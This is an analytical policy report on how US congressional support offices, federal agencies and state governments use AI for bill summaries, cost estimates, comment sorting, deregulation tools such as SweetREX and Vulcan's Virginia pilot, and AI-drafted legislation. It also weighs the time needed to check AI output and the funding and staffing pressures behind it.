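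CRS was right not to publish unchecked summaries from the models it tested, but that doesn't mean thousands of bills should have nothing. For a bill that no analyst will ever reach, the choice is between a blank space and a clearly labelled machine summary with page references, and an aide who finds nothing will probably paste the bill into a chatbot anyway. Donfried's rule for impossible deadlines, to offer something smaller but accurate, would also apply here. CRS could start by listing the statutes each bill amends and the agencies it names, which is much easier to get right than a full summary.

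### Other AI tools at CRS

Since the trial, CRS has concentrated on using AI for the steps around writing a summary. Donfried described breaking the work into tasks and looking for those AI could take over. Her written testimony listed seven such uses, which CRS expects would let its current staff produce significantly more summaries. One of the first would identify bills heading to the floor so that analysts can concentrate on them. That would save some time, but CRS already covers nearly all floor bills, so it would reduce the backlog only if analysts used the saved hours for other bills. Florman's bot, a spare-time project, does something similar, which suggests that CRS could have such a tool soon.

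The Text Analysis Program could do more to reduce the backlog. CRS has worked on it since 2011 and renewed it in 2022. The program finds bills with similar wording, within one Congress or across several. Members often reintroduce old bills, so an analyst who finds a nearly identical predecessor can adapt its summary. House staff can also use the program, but the Library does not consider it authoritative enough for the public. According to the newsletter First Branch Forecast, readers could judge the strength of a match themselves if the program displayed it. Its team has a stake, having built a rival prototype, BillMap.

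CRS also uses AI to write code for interactive graphics, and since 2023 it has built five data models on subjects including health insurance prices and student loans. Its tool most relevant to oversight sorts public comments on proposed regulations into supportive, neutral and opposed, with checks on the results. A committee could learn within days roughly how many of 700,000 comments on an air-quality rule support or oppose it, which no congressional office could work out by hand.

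This falls short of the system Caputo imagines, in which an aide could ask which assumptions drive an agency's cost estimate. A count of supporters and opponents mostly measures how well each side organised its letter-writing. The most important comment may be one engineer's technical objection, which a tool would hide by filing it under "opposed" with 50,000 form letters. A model that grouped comments by argument and identified the ones the agency failed to answer would help a committee much more.

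Simple software can also help. Federal law requires agencies to send the Government Publishing Office copies of many of their reports to Congress. Dave Zvenyach, a government technology specialist working with the American Governance Institute, compared the reports the office had received with the House Clerk's list of required reports. The office had received about 1,060 of the nearly 3,300 reports on the list, plus about 400 that were not on it. Some of the missing reports may have gone to committees without a copy to the office. Even so, a committee that knows which reports are missing can ask for them, and AI systems can then analyse them.

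### The money

The Library asked for an extra $5.4 million for fiscal 2027 to set up a central AI platform, on which it could develop models for CRS and for its own collections. Newlen, by then acting Librarian of Congress, told appropriators that without one "we will be left behind, as will Congress", according to Bloomberg Law's *Congress Must Fund AI to Boost Its Research, Librarian Says* (2026). CRS separately asked for a $3.5 million increase, including $1.6 million a year for five specialists in data science and AI and for licences. Most of the rest would pay for other staff and research materials. Salaries and benefits take up 94 percent of CRS's budget, and it has already cut some research materials to absorb rising costs.

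The two AI requests total $7 million, about a tenth of one percent of what Congress spent on the legislative branch in 2026. The House's spending bill for 2027, as it stood in summer 2026, mostly left such investments out. Donfried warned in her written testimony that the gains from the seven planned uses depended on money for a platform in fiscal 2027, but at the hearing she suggested that CRS might pay for separate pieces with funds left over at the end of the year.

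CRS needs a secure platform mainly for confidential work. It promises never to reveal what a member asked, so analysts can't put a member's request into a free chatbot. A platform that kept confidential material inside the Library would let them use AI on the 75,000 or so requests they answer each year, and those answers are probably worth more to oversight than bill summaries. Introduced bills are already public, so CRS could use ordinary paid AI licences to improve its summaries of them while it waits for a secure platform.

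Donfried also told Representative Stephanie Bice that, with a platform, the Library could train a model on legislative data and use it to produce summaries. The case for training a model is weaker. The failure of free chatbots in 2024 does not show that Congress needs its own model. The comparison planned for fiscal 2027 may show that a commercial model works well enough if it has access to current law, and CRS should have that result before it pays to train anything. The stronger argument for a congressional platform is that members may not want their research arm to rely on companies that Congress regulates.

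The Library's older systems need money too. On 16 June 2026 AI bots sent so many requests to Congress.gov that the site began to crash. When the Library made visitors prove they were human, 98 percent of the traffic disappeared. Much of that traffic apparently came from people building tools on legislative data. Congress ought to encourage such tools, because a chatbot that can't read the official record will rely on less reliable sources. The Library had lacked the money to finish moving the site to the cloud, where it could handle more traffic.

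### Audits at GAO

GAO depends less than CRS on a model's ability to write publishable text. An auditor can have a model search thousands of contract files for unusual payments, then check the originals and decide whether the payments are improper. A false lead takes up some of the auditor's time but never reaches Congress. Missed payments are the more dangerous error, and GAO can estimate how common they are by having people read a random sample of the files the model did not flag. GAO has its own Innovation Lab and, according to Roll Call's *Lawmakers wrestle with congressional use of AI amid rising risk of deepfakes* (2024), was among the congressional offices that described possible uses of AI to House members in January 2024.

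GAO has better material to search than most of Congress does. Federal law gives it a right to agencies' records, though agencies don't always hand them over. An agency can't get the same benefit just by buying a better chatbot, because the benefit comes from an outsider reading its files. GAO is therefore one of the more likely places for AI to narrow the gap in analytical capacity between Congress and the executive.

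GAO's technology assessment team explains AI, among other technologies, to members who have to legislate on it. Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation told Transformer that congressional aides come to him because their boss "wants to do something on AI" and has given them no other direction. Many offices get their expertise from company briefings, or from technical fellows paid from outside Congress. Critics think some of the fellowship programmes are too close to the technology industry. Kosar likes the fellowships but asks why Congress relies on the private sector for expertise it could hire itself.

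The team makes up only about 3 percent of GAO's staff. Expanding it would be cheaper than reviving the Office of Technology Assessment, and the team already has managers, security clearances and a reputation. But it can grow only if GAO grows or moves staff from audits.

### Cost estimates at CBO

CBO must produce estimates for bills approved by committees, and it also produces them for bills that the House plans to pass under suspension of the rules, a fast procedure for measures with wide support (CBO 2026). Each estimate compares what the government would spend under current law with what it would spend if the bill passed.

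AI could help CBO analyse, for example, a hypothetical bill that cuts the waiting period for a disability benefit from six months to three. An analyst first has to find every programme the bill touches, because people who get the benefit sooner may also qualify for health coverage sooner. A language model is good at this kind of search. The analyst then needs to know how many people are waiting now, which is in the records of the agency that runs the benefit, and how many more would apply if the wait were shorter, which nobody knows for certain. AI can find studies of similar changes and write the code for a simulation. It can't supply records that CBO has no right to see, such as the student-aid data, and CBO still has to decide which study to believe and defend that decision.

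Requiring work to be publishable without correction would make little sense for cost estimates, because forecasts miss. CBO can compare its estimates with what programmes later cost. It could test AI the same way by having a model estimate the cost of old bills for which the actual cost is now known, provided the model had no access to information from after the bills passed. That would give CBO a measured error rate, which is more useful than a reviewer's impression.

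Members can already ask a chatbot what a bill would cost and get a number in seconds. Self's tool, which drafts impact statements, comes close to doing this. The danger is that each side will find a model or a prompt that gives the number it wants. CBO is valuable largely because it produces one estimate that both parties have to argue from, so its reputation matters more as rival estimates become easier to produce. AI would help CBO most by speeding up that estimate, because a figure that arrives after the vote is no use to the committee.

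### Fewer people to use the tools

CRS, GAO and CBO have fewer experts to use such tools than they once had. Noveck (2025) told a House subcommittee that their in-house expertise had shrunk by 45 percent since the mid-1970s. If that figure refers to staff numbers, each employee would have to produce about 80 percent more for the offices to match their output then.

In 2025, House appropriators released their proposed cuts on the same day that another House committee held a hearing on why the United States must lead in AI, as an opinion piece in The Hill pointed out. The 2025 cut to GAO failed, but the May 2026 bill would cut its funding by about a quarter. If staff fell in proportion, GAO would lose more than 800 people, which is more than CRS employs. The remaining staff would need to be about a third more productive to do the same amount of work.

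First Branch Forecast attributes part of the pressure on the research offices to the rising cost of security and building repairs, which are paid for from the same small budget. AI tools also require spending on security, and someone has to check their output.

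## Drafting rules and bills with AI

Checking matters most when the text will be binding, because a wrong word in a regulation or statute can cost people money or make a railway less safe. Staff in both the executive branch and Congress now use AI to draft such text. At the Transportation Department, senior officials want AI to write the rules and employees to correct them. In the House, members' offices and outside groups send unsolicited AI-written bills to a small office of lawyers.

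### The Transportation Department's plan

In December 2025 more than 100 employees of the Transportation Department, including division heads and senior lawyers, attended a demonstration of Google's Gemini. According to the investigative newsroom ProPublica, the presenter said that Gemini could do 80 to 90 percent of the work of writing regulations and staff could do the rest. He asked the audience for a topic, typed in keywords and got back something that looked like a notice of proposed rulemaking, in which an agency sets out a planned rule and invites comments. One employee recalled that the document lacked the text that would go into the Code of Federal Regulations, where the government publishes its binding rules.

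A rule's code text tells people what they must do, while the preamble, which is usually much longer, explains why. Gemini had produced a preamble but no code text, and the presenter reportedly dismissed most of what goes into preambles as "word salad". The code text may have been missing because the prompt was vague. A rule writer who gave Gemini the statute, the existing rule and clear instructions would probably have got it as well. But to write those instructions, someone would have had to decide what the rule should require, which takes most of the expertise.

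In January 2026 the department's general counsel, Gregory Zerzan, told a meeting that getting a draft rule out of Gemini should take no more than 20 minutes. He wanted rules to go from an idea to a complete draft in 30 days, ready for the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), the White House office that reviews major regulations. He said the rules needed only to be "good enough", not very good, and added, "We're flooding the zone." An employee told ProPublica that the department had already used AI to draft a still-unpublished Federal Aviation Administration rule.

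Some officials doubted how much of this was real. Zerzan had called the department the "point of the spear" of a federal effort, but four senior technology officials in the administration knew of no plan to use AI for rulemaking at other agencies. Two of them questioned the department's claim to be leading anything, and one said, "I think it's very much a marketing thing." The four officials may have been uninformed, since the Treasury has reported a tool that identifies regulations to rescind and drafts the documents, as Ascher (2026) notes in *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking*.

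The department also has fewer people to correct the drafts. Its workforce has shrunk by almost 4,000 from about 57,000 since President Trump returned to office, and the losses include more than 100 attorneys. Mike Horton, its acting chief AI officer until August 2025, compared the plan to having a high school intern write the rules and warned that people would get hurt. Current models write much better than an intern, but the loss of attorneys leaves the department badly placed to supervise their work.

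### Which steps AI shortens

The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 sets the basic procedure for federal regulations. An agency that wants to repeal a rule generally has to write a new one, and the process typically takes a year, according to Government Executive (2025).

| Step | What the agency does | What AI can shorten |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation | Studies the problem, the statute, and the likely costs and benefits | Legal and literature searches, but not the collection of new data |
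| Proposal | Writes the code text and the preamble | Most of the writing |
| Clearance | Has its own lawyers and, for major rules, OIRA review the draft | Little |
| Comment | Publishes the proposal and waits, often 30 or 60 days | Nothing |
| Response | Reads the comments and answers the significant ones | Sorting and summarising |
| Final rule | Revises the text, explains it and clears it again | Most of the writing |

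Writing is often not the slowest part of making a rule. For example, the Department of Transportation proposed *Administrative Rulemaking, Guidance, and Enforcement Procedures* (2026), a rule about its own rulemaking procedures, on 16 May 2025. It took comments for a month and received 18. A lawyer could read those in an afternoon, but the final version appeared on 27 April 2026, more than ten months after the comments closed. A rule about internal procedure was probably not urgent, but a faster draft would still have made little difference.

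The same rule lengthens the process for regulations that would cost the economy $100 million or more a year. The department must now publish an extra notice for comment on them, either before or after the main proposal. Zerzan's 30 days end when the draft goes to OIRA, so they exclude all later steps.

Waiting periods can overlap, however. An agency has to wait a month for comments on one proposal, but if it can write 40, it can wait for comments on all of them at once. Faster drafting is therefore likely to increase the number of rules more than it speeds up any one of them. This would mean more work for everyone who has to read the proposals, including congressional staff.

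AI has made more visible progress with public comments. Lee (2026) reported in *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* that the Transportation Department uses agentic AI to categorise comments and detect their sentiment, and that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention has a tool that sorts them into support, opposition and neutral. A court can strike down a rule if the agency failed to answer a significant comment, so a bad summary puts the rule at risk. Ascher doubts that an agency can always verify an AI summary without reading the comments again. An agency could test the software by running it on an old rulemaking and comparing its summary with the one staff wrote at the time.

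Reviewing public comments may involve less deliberation than it appears to. According to a post on Notice & Comment, the *Yale Journal on Regulation*'s blog, a rule is usually almost final before agencies ask for comments, and agencies often hire contractors to read them. When they do, AI mostly replaces the contractor's summary.

### DOGE's deregulation tool

DOGE's slides from July 2025 describe a more ambitious plan for a tool that would analyse about 200,000 federal regulations and help remove half of them by January 2026, the first anniversary of Trump's return to office. The White House had not formally endorsed the whole plan, according to The Express Tribune's *DOGE deploys AI to target thousands of federal regulations*.

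The tool was SweetREX, named after Christopher Sweet, a DOGE associate who was a third-year economics undergraduate. It runs mainly on Gemini, and DOGE used it on more than a thousand sections of Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) regulations, according to Notice & Comment's *FAR from the APA*. Democracy Forward, a legal advocacy group, used freedom of information requests to obtain the instructions, which explain how the tool works (HUD's *SweetREX Deregulation AI Decision Tool* (2026)).

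SweetREX puts each section of a regulation in its own spreadsheet row and marks whether a statute requires it. Policy staff agree or disagree with each marking, then look at clauses that the software proposes to cut. Lawyers review the spreadsheet and upload it, and the software returns a marked-up regulation and draft rulemaking documents. Once the public has commented, the software groups the comments by argument. Staff choose which arguments belong in the final rule, and SweetREX drafts the rule.

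Staff make the final decisions, but the instructions treat deletion as "the default case". An employee who wants to keep a section marked for removal has to justify it in three or four sentences, while removing a section that the software would keep takes about one sentence. The difference is trivial for a single section, but over a thousand sections, tired reviewers have an incentive to agree to deletions.

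The software also applies nine criteria. Some are legal, such as whether a rule rests on the best reading of its statute, the test courts have used since *Loper Bright*. Others are policy judgements, such as whether a rule's costs to private parties outweigh its public benefits. Caputo hoped AI would expose value judgements inside technical work, but SweetREX mixes them with legal findings in one spreadsheet.

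DOGE took the criteria partly from a presidential order and wrote them into a prompt of more than 8,000 words. This is closer to Rozenshtein's prediction than the tools that screen grants for forbidden subjects are, because one prompt from the president's team supplies the first answer on every section. But officials can overrule that answer, so the tool is much weaker than a model they must obey.

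DOGE put the time saved at 93 percent. In its slides, DOGE assumed that lawyers need ten hours to analyse and answer more than 100,000 comments, or about a third of a second per comment. In FedScoop's *DOGE pitched AI-fueled 'regulation extermination' tool to HUD*, a former Labor Department official said this kind of review often took weeks, even for rules the department wanted out quickly. The main problem is that DOGE allowed only 12 minutes for the same task with AI, and nobody can check a summary of 100,000 comments in that time. A more realistic estimate for the lawyers would make the saving look larger.

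### What the agencies have published

DOGE fell far short of its target of removing 100,000 rules. By the end of September 2025 agencies had taken 646 deregulatory actions, 218 of which changed the Code of Federal Regulations, according to OIRA's *Regulatory Reform Results for Fiscal Year 2025*. One action can remove many rules, but those 218 would have had to remove more than 450 each, on average, to meet the target. Bloomberg Law found in March 2026 that the administration had eliminated only a handful of big-ticket rules (Bloustein School's *Trump's Actions to Slash Red Tape Fall Short of Early Promises* (2026)).

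It is also unclear how much of this AI wrote. In its slides, DOGE credited the tool with "100% of deregulations" at the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. But a person familiar with the HUD documents told FedScoop in May 2026 that the documents don't show whether the department wrote or rescinded any rule because of SweetREX. HUD's use case inventory doesn't list the tool.

The Transportation Department has published several major changes since the demonstration. In June 2026 it rescinded part of its civil rights regulations (Claims Journal's *Trump Transportation Department Rescinds 'Disparate Impact' Civil Rights Regulation* (2026)) and proposed to drop the brake pedal requirement for cars with higher levels of automation (Law360's *NHTSA Floats Rule Nixing Brake Pedals In Autonomous Vehicles*). It is not publicly known whether Gemini drafted any part of either. Ascher thinks the law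 may not require agencies to disclose every use of AI in a rulemaking, and suggests that members of the public file comments arguing for disclosure, because an agency probably has to respond with reasons. The law firm Mintz (2025) described a lawsuit over agencies' alleged failure to answer freedom of information requests about their use of AI.

In August 2026, Lee reported warnings from former officials that courts could overturn rules made with AI. Judges set aside a rule as "arbitrary and capricious" if, for example, the agency overlooked an important part of the problem or gave reasons that contradict its own evidence. Ascher goes further in *Trump Administration Official Says Quiet Part Out Loud on AI-in-Government Plans* (2026), arguing that an agency that only proofreads a model's output may not have made a reasoned decision at all, though no court has tested this.

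*FAR from the APA* makes the related objection that an agency can't know which factors shaped a commercial model's output, and that the usual way of buying commercial software gives it no right to find out. This is less persuasive, because judges already review the agency's stated reasons and the record behind them, not what officials were thinking. An AI draft would probably survive review if its reasons were sound and staff had properly checked them, so most of the legal risk comes from errors nobody caught.

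In principle, Zerzan's schedule leaves plenty of time to catch them, since producing a draft takes only 20 minutes of a 30-day month. The department's AI policy of July 2026 also calls for more oversight of uses with greater impact (Department of Transportation (2026)), so a safety regulation should get close review. Whether staff can do that review depends on how many other drafts are waiting.

### The House Office of Legislative Counsel

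The attorneys in the House's drafting office have no control over how many AI drafts they receive. In August 2026, Politico interviewed eight current and former officials who have worked with the office. According to The Next Web, four congressional staffers told Politico that using AI to draft bills was becoming routine. Someone who has advised the office on the technology said that it spends longer fixing AI-drafted bills than it would take to draft them from scratch. This is one anonymous person's estimate, and the office has published no figures for the hours involved, but the estimate is consistent with what others told Politico about errors in the drafts.

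Some AI-drafted text comes from outside Congress. One staffer said that people and organisations were asking Claude or ChatGPT to write legislative language (Gizmodo). Lobbyists supplied model bills long before AI, but they usually had to pay a lawyer to write them. Now anyone can send an office 20 pages that look like a statute without hiring a lawyer.

Burke, who heads the office, testified in March 2026 that it had 78 attorneys, five more than in April 2025. Of these, 58 percent had less than ten years' service, up from 40 percent in 2018. In the Congress of 2023–24, the office prepared more than 760 bills and amendments per attorney, based on the number of attorneys it had at the end of that Congress.

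Requests had already jumped in early 2025, before the House bought its Copilot licences, so AI did not create this workload. But AI drafts take attorneys' time away from their other work. Burke said in 2025 that excessive workload already kept the office from holding enough of the sessions in which attorneys draft a bill with a member's staff and, in doing so, teach them to understand legislation.

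### Why small errors matter in a statute

The AI-generated drafts contain wrong terms and incorrect citations, and they miss details (Engadget's *AI-generated bills are reportedly causing problems in the Capitol*). In a statute, even errors that look like simple copyediting faults can change what people are entitled to.

Much legislation consists of instructions to edit existing law. For example, a bill might strike "thirty days" from a section and insert "sixty days". If the AI model drafting it relied on an old version of the section, those words may no longer be there, and the edit can't be made. If they appear twice, the change may apply somewhere the sponsor never considered. Definitions cause similar trouble, because the same phrase can have different meanings in different laws. Officials worry that misquoted provisions and flawed definitions will lead to litigation (NV's *U.S. lawmakers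 increasingly use AI to write legislative proposals*).

Other mistakes are policy choices that end up in a draft without anyone having made them. Wade Ballou, who led the office from 2016 to 2024, gave the example of whether a bill should provide money through a tax credit, a deduction, an exclusion or a grant, and said that AI would miss such nuances. A $1,000 credit cuts a family's tax bill by $1,000. A $1,000 deduction only reduces the income that is taxed, so it is worth $220 to a family that pays 22 percent on its last dollar. An exclusion leaves the money out of the family's income altogether, which can also affect whether the family qualifies for other programmes. A grant reaches people who owe no tax, while an ordinary credit doesn't. A member who asks a chatbot for "$1,000 of help for families" could get any of the four, in fluent legal language, without having chosen between them.

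Ballou may be too pessimistic about what current models can do, since a good one can explain all these differences if asked. But a staffer who doesn't know there is a choice won't ask. TaxProf Blog's *AI Slop Floods Legislative Counsel After Decades of Declining Congressional Capacity* (2026) contrasts this with the work of Ward Hussey, who drafted most of the tax law for much of the postwar period. Members would agree on a concept, and Hussey would question their staff about its consequences and the alternatives before anyone wrote the text. The House tax committee gave up this order in the mid-1990s, when its chairman began to require legislative language before the committee met to amend a bill. AI makes it even easier to start with text rather than a concept.

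*Loper Bright* makes such mistakes more serious, because an agency can no longer count on judges to accept its reasonable reading of an unclear phrase. Sanders and Schneier predict that AI will help Congress write more detailed laws, but each added detail is another place for such a mistake.

### The hours involved

Suppose the office receives 100 requests and an attorney needs 10 hours to draft each bill from scratch. If the same requests arrive as AI drafts and each takes 12 hours to correct, the office needs 200 more hours.

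| Case | Calculation | Attorney hours |
|---|---|---|
| All from scratch | 100 × 10 | 1,000 |
| All AI drafts | 100 × 12 | 1,200 |
| Half AI drafts | 50 × 10 + 50 × 12 | 1,100 |
| Better AI drafts, more requests | 160 × 7 | 1,120 |

With only 1,000 hours available, the office could finish 83 of the 100 AI-drafted bills. In the last case, the drafts are good enough to save the attorney three hours each, but the office is still overloaded because easy drafting has brought in 60 more requests. So better models won't necessarily shorten the queue.

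The House could save time overall even as the queue gets longer. If 100 members' offices each saved three hours by sending an attorney a chatbot's draft instead of explaining their idea, the offices would save 300 hours and the attorneys would lose 200. But the time saved would be aides' time, and the attorneys are a small group of specialists whom Congress needs years to train.

Even an attorney who throws the draft away and starts again has to find out which parts the member wanted and which the model made up, and that takes longer than reading it. A half-page description of the member's aim would often be more useful than 20 pages of text. Ascher advises agencies not to use AI where checking the result takes as much effort as doing the work, and that applies here too.

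TaxProf Blog suggests a better use: staff work through a proposal with AI in several rounds before anyone treats its output as a bill. A chatbot could ask an aide the questions Hussey used to ask, such as who qualifies, what happens to people who owe no tax and when the programme ends. The attorney would then get the aide's answers instead of a draft that looks finished. The office wouldn't have to trust the model's legal drafting, and the aide would learn from working through the questions.

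### Who checks

An agency that drafts with AI also has to check the drafts, so its leaders have some reason to stop using AI where it takes more time than it saves. In the House, a member's office saves the drafting time but the drafting office does the checking, so the member's office has little reason to hold back a poor draft.

House offices can also avoid the check by using the drafting office's "formatting only" track, which the office created to save its lawyers' time for clients who want their advice. Most bills go no further than introduction, but amendments to bills that Congress has to pass are riskier, because a drafting error in an adopted amendment is much more likely to become law. The annual defence bill for 2025 grew from 1,008 pages when it left committee to 1,484 when it passed the House, after members had filed more than 1,387 amendments and the House had agreed to 338.

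If an agency skips its own checking, OIRA may catch the mistakes in a major rule, but people outside the government have to find the rest. Companies will pay lawyers to find an error that costs them money, but passengers are much less likely to notice one that makes a train or a plane slightly less safe. This is a long-standing weakness of fire-alarm oversight. Some rules also take effect before anyone can comment. DOGE's instructions reserve the faster direct final rule for changes unlikely to be controversial, but SweetREX drafts one alongside every ordinary proposal because the extra effort is minimal.

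Judges review a rule only if someone sues, and by then companies may have spent months complying with it. An agency can usually correct its own mistake with another rule, which typically takes about a year. Congress has to pass a new statute to correct an old one. DOGE also planned to use its software to write new federal statutes, according to Jacobin's *Trump Officials Built an AI Tool to Turbocharge Deregulation* (2026). If a member introduced such a bill, the House's 78 attorneys could end up correcting AI drafts from the executive branch as well as from House members.

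## Governors' agencies and state legislatures

The 50 US state legislatures differ far more from one another than the House does from the Senate. California's members work full time and have large staffs, while some legislatures meet for only a few weeks a year and their members do most of their own research. If existing analytical capacity determines who gains from AI, the effect should be easier to see in the states than in Congress.

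Political scientists often rank state legislatures with Peverill Squire's index, which compares members' pay, session length and staff per member with those of Congress. South Dakota scores low on staff. It has the smallest legislative staff in the country, roughly 60 people who help with research and drafting, according to The Economist's *Artificial intelligence is creeping into American lawmaking* (2026). That is little more than one staffer for every two of its 105 legislators. The US House's drafting office alone has 78 attorneys. Kent Roe, a state representative, also works as a farmland appraiser and sits on the board of a utility company. He legislates for up to 40 days a year, while the governor's agencies work all year.

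### Virginia's review of regulations

Glenn Youngkin, a Republican who became governor of Virginia in 2022, told agencies to cut a quarter of their regulatory requirements and created the Office of Regulatory Management (ORM) to oversee the work. By July 2025, agencies had "streamlined" 26.8 percent of the requirements, according to his office's *Governor Glenn Youngkin Issues Executive Order 51* (2025). Youngkin then ordered agencies to use AI to find more to streamline. ORM had hired Vulcan Technologies, a start-up, for a three-month pilot that cost $150,000, VPM News' *Youngkin turns to AI firm* (2025) reported. In Route Fifty's *Inside Virginia's AI-driven streamlining of regulations* (2025), Vulcan's chief executive, Tanner Jones, said the consulting firm Deloitte had bid about ten times as much.

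Vulcan put the state's regulations, the relevant statutes and court decisions into one database and split the regulations into separate provisions. AI agents looked for the legal authority for each one. Reeve Bull, who ran ORM, uses a fee to explain how the provisions were sorted (Bull, in *AI-Empowered Regulatory Reform*). If the statute requires the agency to charge $100, the provision is mandatory, and only the legislature can change it. If the statute requires a fee but doesn't set the amount, the amount is discretionary and the agency may lower it. If the agency charges $200 where the statute allows $100, it has no authority for the higher fee and has to correct it.

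The method depends on finding all the relevant law. The Virginia Office of Regulatory Management admitted in its *End of Administration Report* (2026) that regulations often cite only some of the statutes behind them and almost never cite federal requirements. When citations are missing, the tool has to search all of Virginia and federal law, which takes much longer and tends to produce false positives. If a rule requires yearly inspections and cites a state law that only permits them, while an uncited federal law makes them a condition of funding, the tool might mark the inspections as discretionary. An official who trusted that result could cost the state the funding.

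Vulcan's tool also estimated costs and benefits. Bull says that a very preliminary estimate took about 20 seconds, and one that searched the web for studies took 15 to 20 minutes. Where the tool found no source, it guessed and disclosed the guess. Officials could use the results to decide which rules to examine first, a sensible use of rough estimates. The ranking may still favour deleting rules, because compliance costs are usually easier to find than the value of accidents prevented.

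### What Virginia cut

By January 2026, Virginia had streamlined 119,784 of its 335,511 requirements, or 35.7 percent. That was about 30,000 more than in July 2025, but agencies were also still making cuts they had found themselves, and the Office of Regulatory Management (ORM) does not say how many of the cuts came from AI.

Requirements counted as "streamlined" were not always deleted. When the cosmetology board cut compulsory training from 1,500 hours to 1,000, ORM counted a third of the associated requirements as eliminated. The housing department, which had nearly half of all the requirements, judged 98.5 percent of its own to be critical to health, safety and welfare. It therefore received partial credit for savings from its building code changes, which it estimated at $24,102 per new house. The housing and transportation departments together account for 77 percent of the statewide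 reduction.

The savings figure is no more reliable. Youngkin's press secretary said the office had asked each agency to calculate the savings from its own changes, according to Reason's *Virginia Is Using AI To Identify Illegal and Redundant Regulations*. Cary Coglianese, a regulation scholar at the University of Pennsylvania, told VPM News that some of the deleted text may have been rules nobody read any more, in which case removing it saves little.

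The guidance documents, in which agencies explain their rules, are better evidence of what AI added. Agencies had already cut 47.9 percent of the words when Youngkin signed the order, and the final figure was 49.7 percent. Nearly all of the reduction came from deleting whole documents. Vulcan's tool had suggested cutting most documents by 10 to 50 percent, but many agencies told ORM they didn't have time to act on these suggestions. Staff who know the programmes still have to read each edit, even when a model proposes edits to millions of words in days.

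### Who checked

Agencies received Vulcan's reports and decided what to change. Bull argues that reviewing the AI's output is far faster than doing the analysis from scratch. That is surely true when a fee doesn't match its statute, since the official only has to compare two numbers. But deciding whether an inspection rule still prevents accidents takes almost as much knowledge with the tool as without it.

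Few people outside the executive were following the project. VPM News asked well-known housing and environmental groups, some Democratic legislators and a member of the state's commission on administrative law, and all of them said they weren't. They may have had a chance to object later, because Virginia posts proposed changes online for comment, but someone who comments on one rule doesn't see how the software chose it.

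Virginia's legislature could have bought the same analysis, as $150,000 is a small sum even for a state legislature. The executive had no advantage in data here, because Vulcan worked from public regulations, statutes and court decisions. A list of rules that go beyond their statutes would be at least as useful to the legislators who wrote the statutes as to the governor. Such an analysis would be close to the system Caputo imagines for Congress. The legislature later passed a 2026 resolution directing JLARC, its audit commission, to study the risks of AI in state government and the options for overseeing it.

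Virginia gives some support to Rozenshtein's prediction that AI will centralise executive power. ORM had only four staff, but with a cheap contractor it could examine the rules of every agency. Jones wants this to go further, and told Route Fifty that elected officials could use such tools to get around "unelected bureaucrats". But the agencies kept the final decision, and the programme depended on one governor. On 30 June 2026 Youngkin's Democratic successor, Abigail Spanberger, rescinded the AI order and the pilot's guidance through *Executive Order 17* (Office of the Governor of Virginia, 2026). Agencies can still use AI but no longer have to, and the attorney general's office, the budget department, a cabinet secretary and the governor's staff now review new rules.

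### Ohio's administrative code

Ohio began using Deloitte's RegExplorer, an AI tool, to cut its rules in 2020, two years before ChatGPT's release. The state planned to spend up to $1.2 million on the project, according to The Center Square. Lieutenant Governor Jon Husted's staff searched the state's regulations with the tool for outdated and duplicate sections. Axios' *Ohio uses AI to eliminate unnecessary words in state administrative code* (2024) reported that they found thousands of pages of rules for lottery games that nobody had played in decades. They also found old requirements to deal with the state in person, and Ohio expected that removing these would save 58,000 hours of labour over ten years.

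By the end of 2023 Ohio had removed 2.2 million of about 17.4 million words. Husted, by then a US senator, put the eventual cut at 5 million words. The tool only flagged text, and the agency that had written a rule decided whether to remove it. This job is easier than Vulcan's because an official can confirm in a minute that a lottery game has ended, while confirming that no law requires a rule can take days.

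Ohio's legislature was also much more involved. A 2022 statute required 28 agencies to cut their regulatory restrictions by 30 percent within three years and to report each year to a joint committee of ten legislators. According to the Ohio House of Representatives' *Agencies Submit Third Year Regulatory Reduction Reports* (2025), all but two met the target. One missed it, and the other had not kept an accurate inventory of its rules. The committee planned to call both in to answer questions.

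The executive ran the AI in both states, but in Ohio the legislature set the target and received the results. Its committee could see which agencies had fallen short without a model of its own. It did have to trust the agencies' counts, which were easy to manipulate because they were based on words such as "shall" and "must". An agency could change "operators must test alarms monthly" to "operators are to test alarms monthly" and claim a cut. A 2025 bill tried to close this loophole for agencies that had missed the deadline. According to the Ohio Legislative Service Commission's analysis of the version the Senate passed, removing such a word would no longer count unless it also removed a duty.

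### Time saved in state agencies

Colorado tested Google's Gemini with executive branch staff, who had to complete training before they got access. The state collected 2,000 examples of use from 150 employees, and a third of those employees saved more than six hours a week, according to McNally, in *A State of the Art Welcome*, a POPVOX Foundation newsletter. Even if the other two thirds saved nothing, the average would be at least two hours, or 5 percent of a 40-hour week.

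Estimates like this usually come from the employees themselves, which makes them weak evidence. A worker has to guess how long a task would have taken without the tool, and may forget the time spent correcting its answer. People who like the tool are also more likely to send in examples.

Virginia has the data for a better test. Its environmental department tried AI that checks permit applications for missing items, and a public dashboard shows how long the department takes to process each permit. The state could compare processing times for similar permits with and without the AI check. Both groups should come from the same months, since processing times fell at several agencies after the dashboard opened.

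### Legislators without staff

South Dakota's legislators share a small research office and have no full-time staff of their own. Amber Hulse, a Republican state senator, uses AI for almost everything, including policy research, constituent email, speeches and bills, The Philadelphia Inquirer reported. She says she can now tell when a colleague's floor speech came from AI. Hulse is close to the best example of how AI could help legislators with the least support, because she had no aides to do this work, while a US senator has dozens. But she also has nobody to check the AI's work, except the lawyers and researchers who review bills.

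Roe's routine shows how far a member can get alone. He runs first drafts of bills through Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, to see whether other states have passed similar laws, and asks it for a "constitutional stress test". To guard against invented answers, he sometimes runs a prompt "ten times or a hundred times over". Repetition exposes random errors, because the answers will disagree, but not mistakes the model makes every time, such as misreading a court decision. Nick Hoheisel, a Republican in the Kansas House, told The Economist that he sees the most invented answers on case law, so the stress test is probably the least reliable part of the routine.

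The best example of AI adding analytical capacity comes from Vermont, where legislators have neither offices nor paid staff. Monique Priestley, a Democratic representative, uses AI to check lobbyists' claims during committee hearings and says, "I've actually caught lobbyists in lies." Until recently, a member without staff would have had to check the claim that evening, after the witness had left. This is one legislator's account, though, and a wrong answer from the model could make an honest lobbyist appear to be lying.

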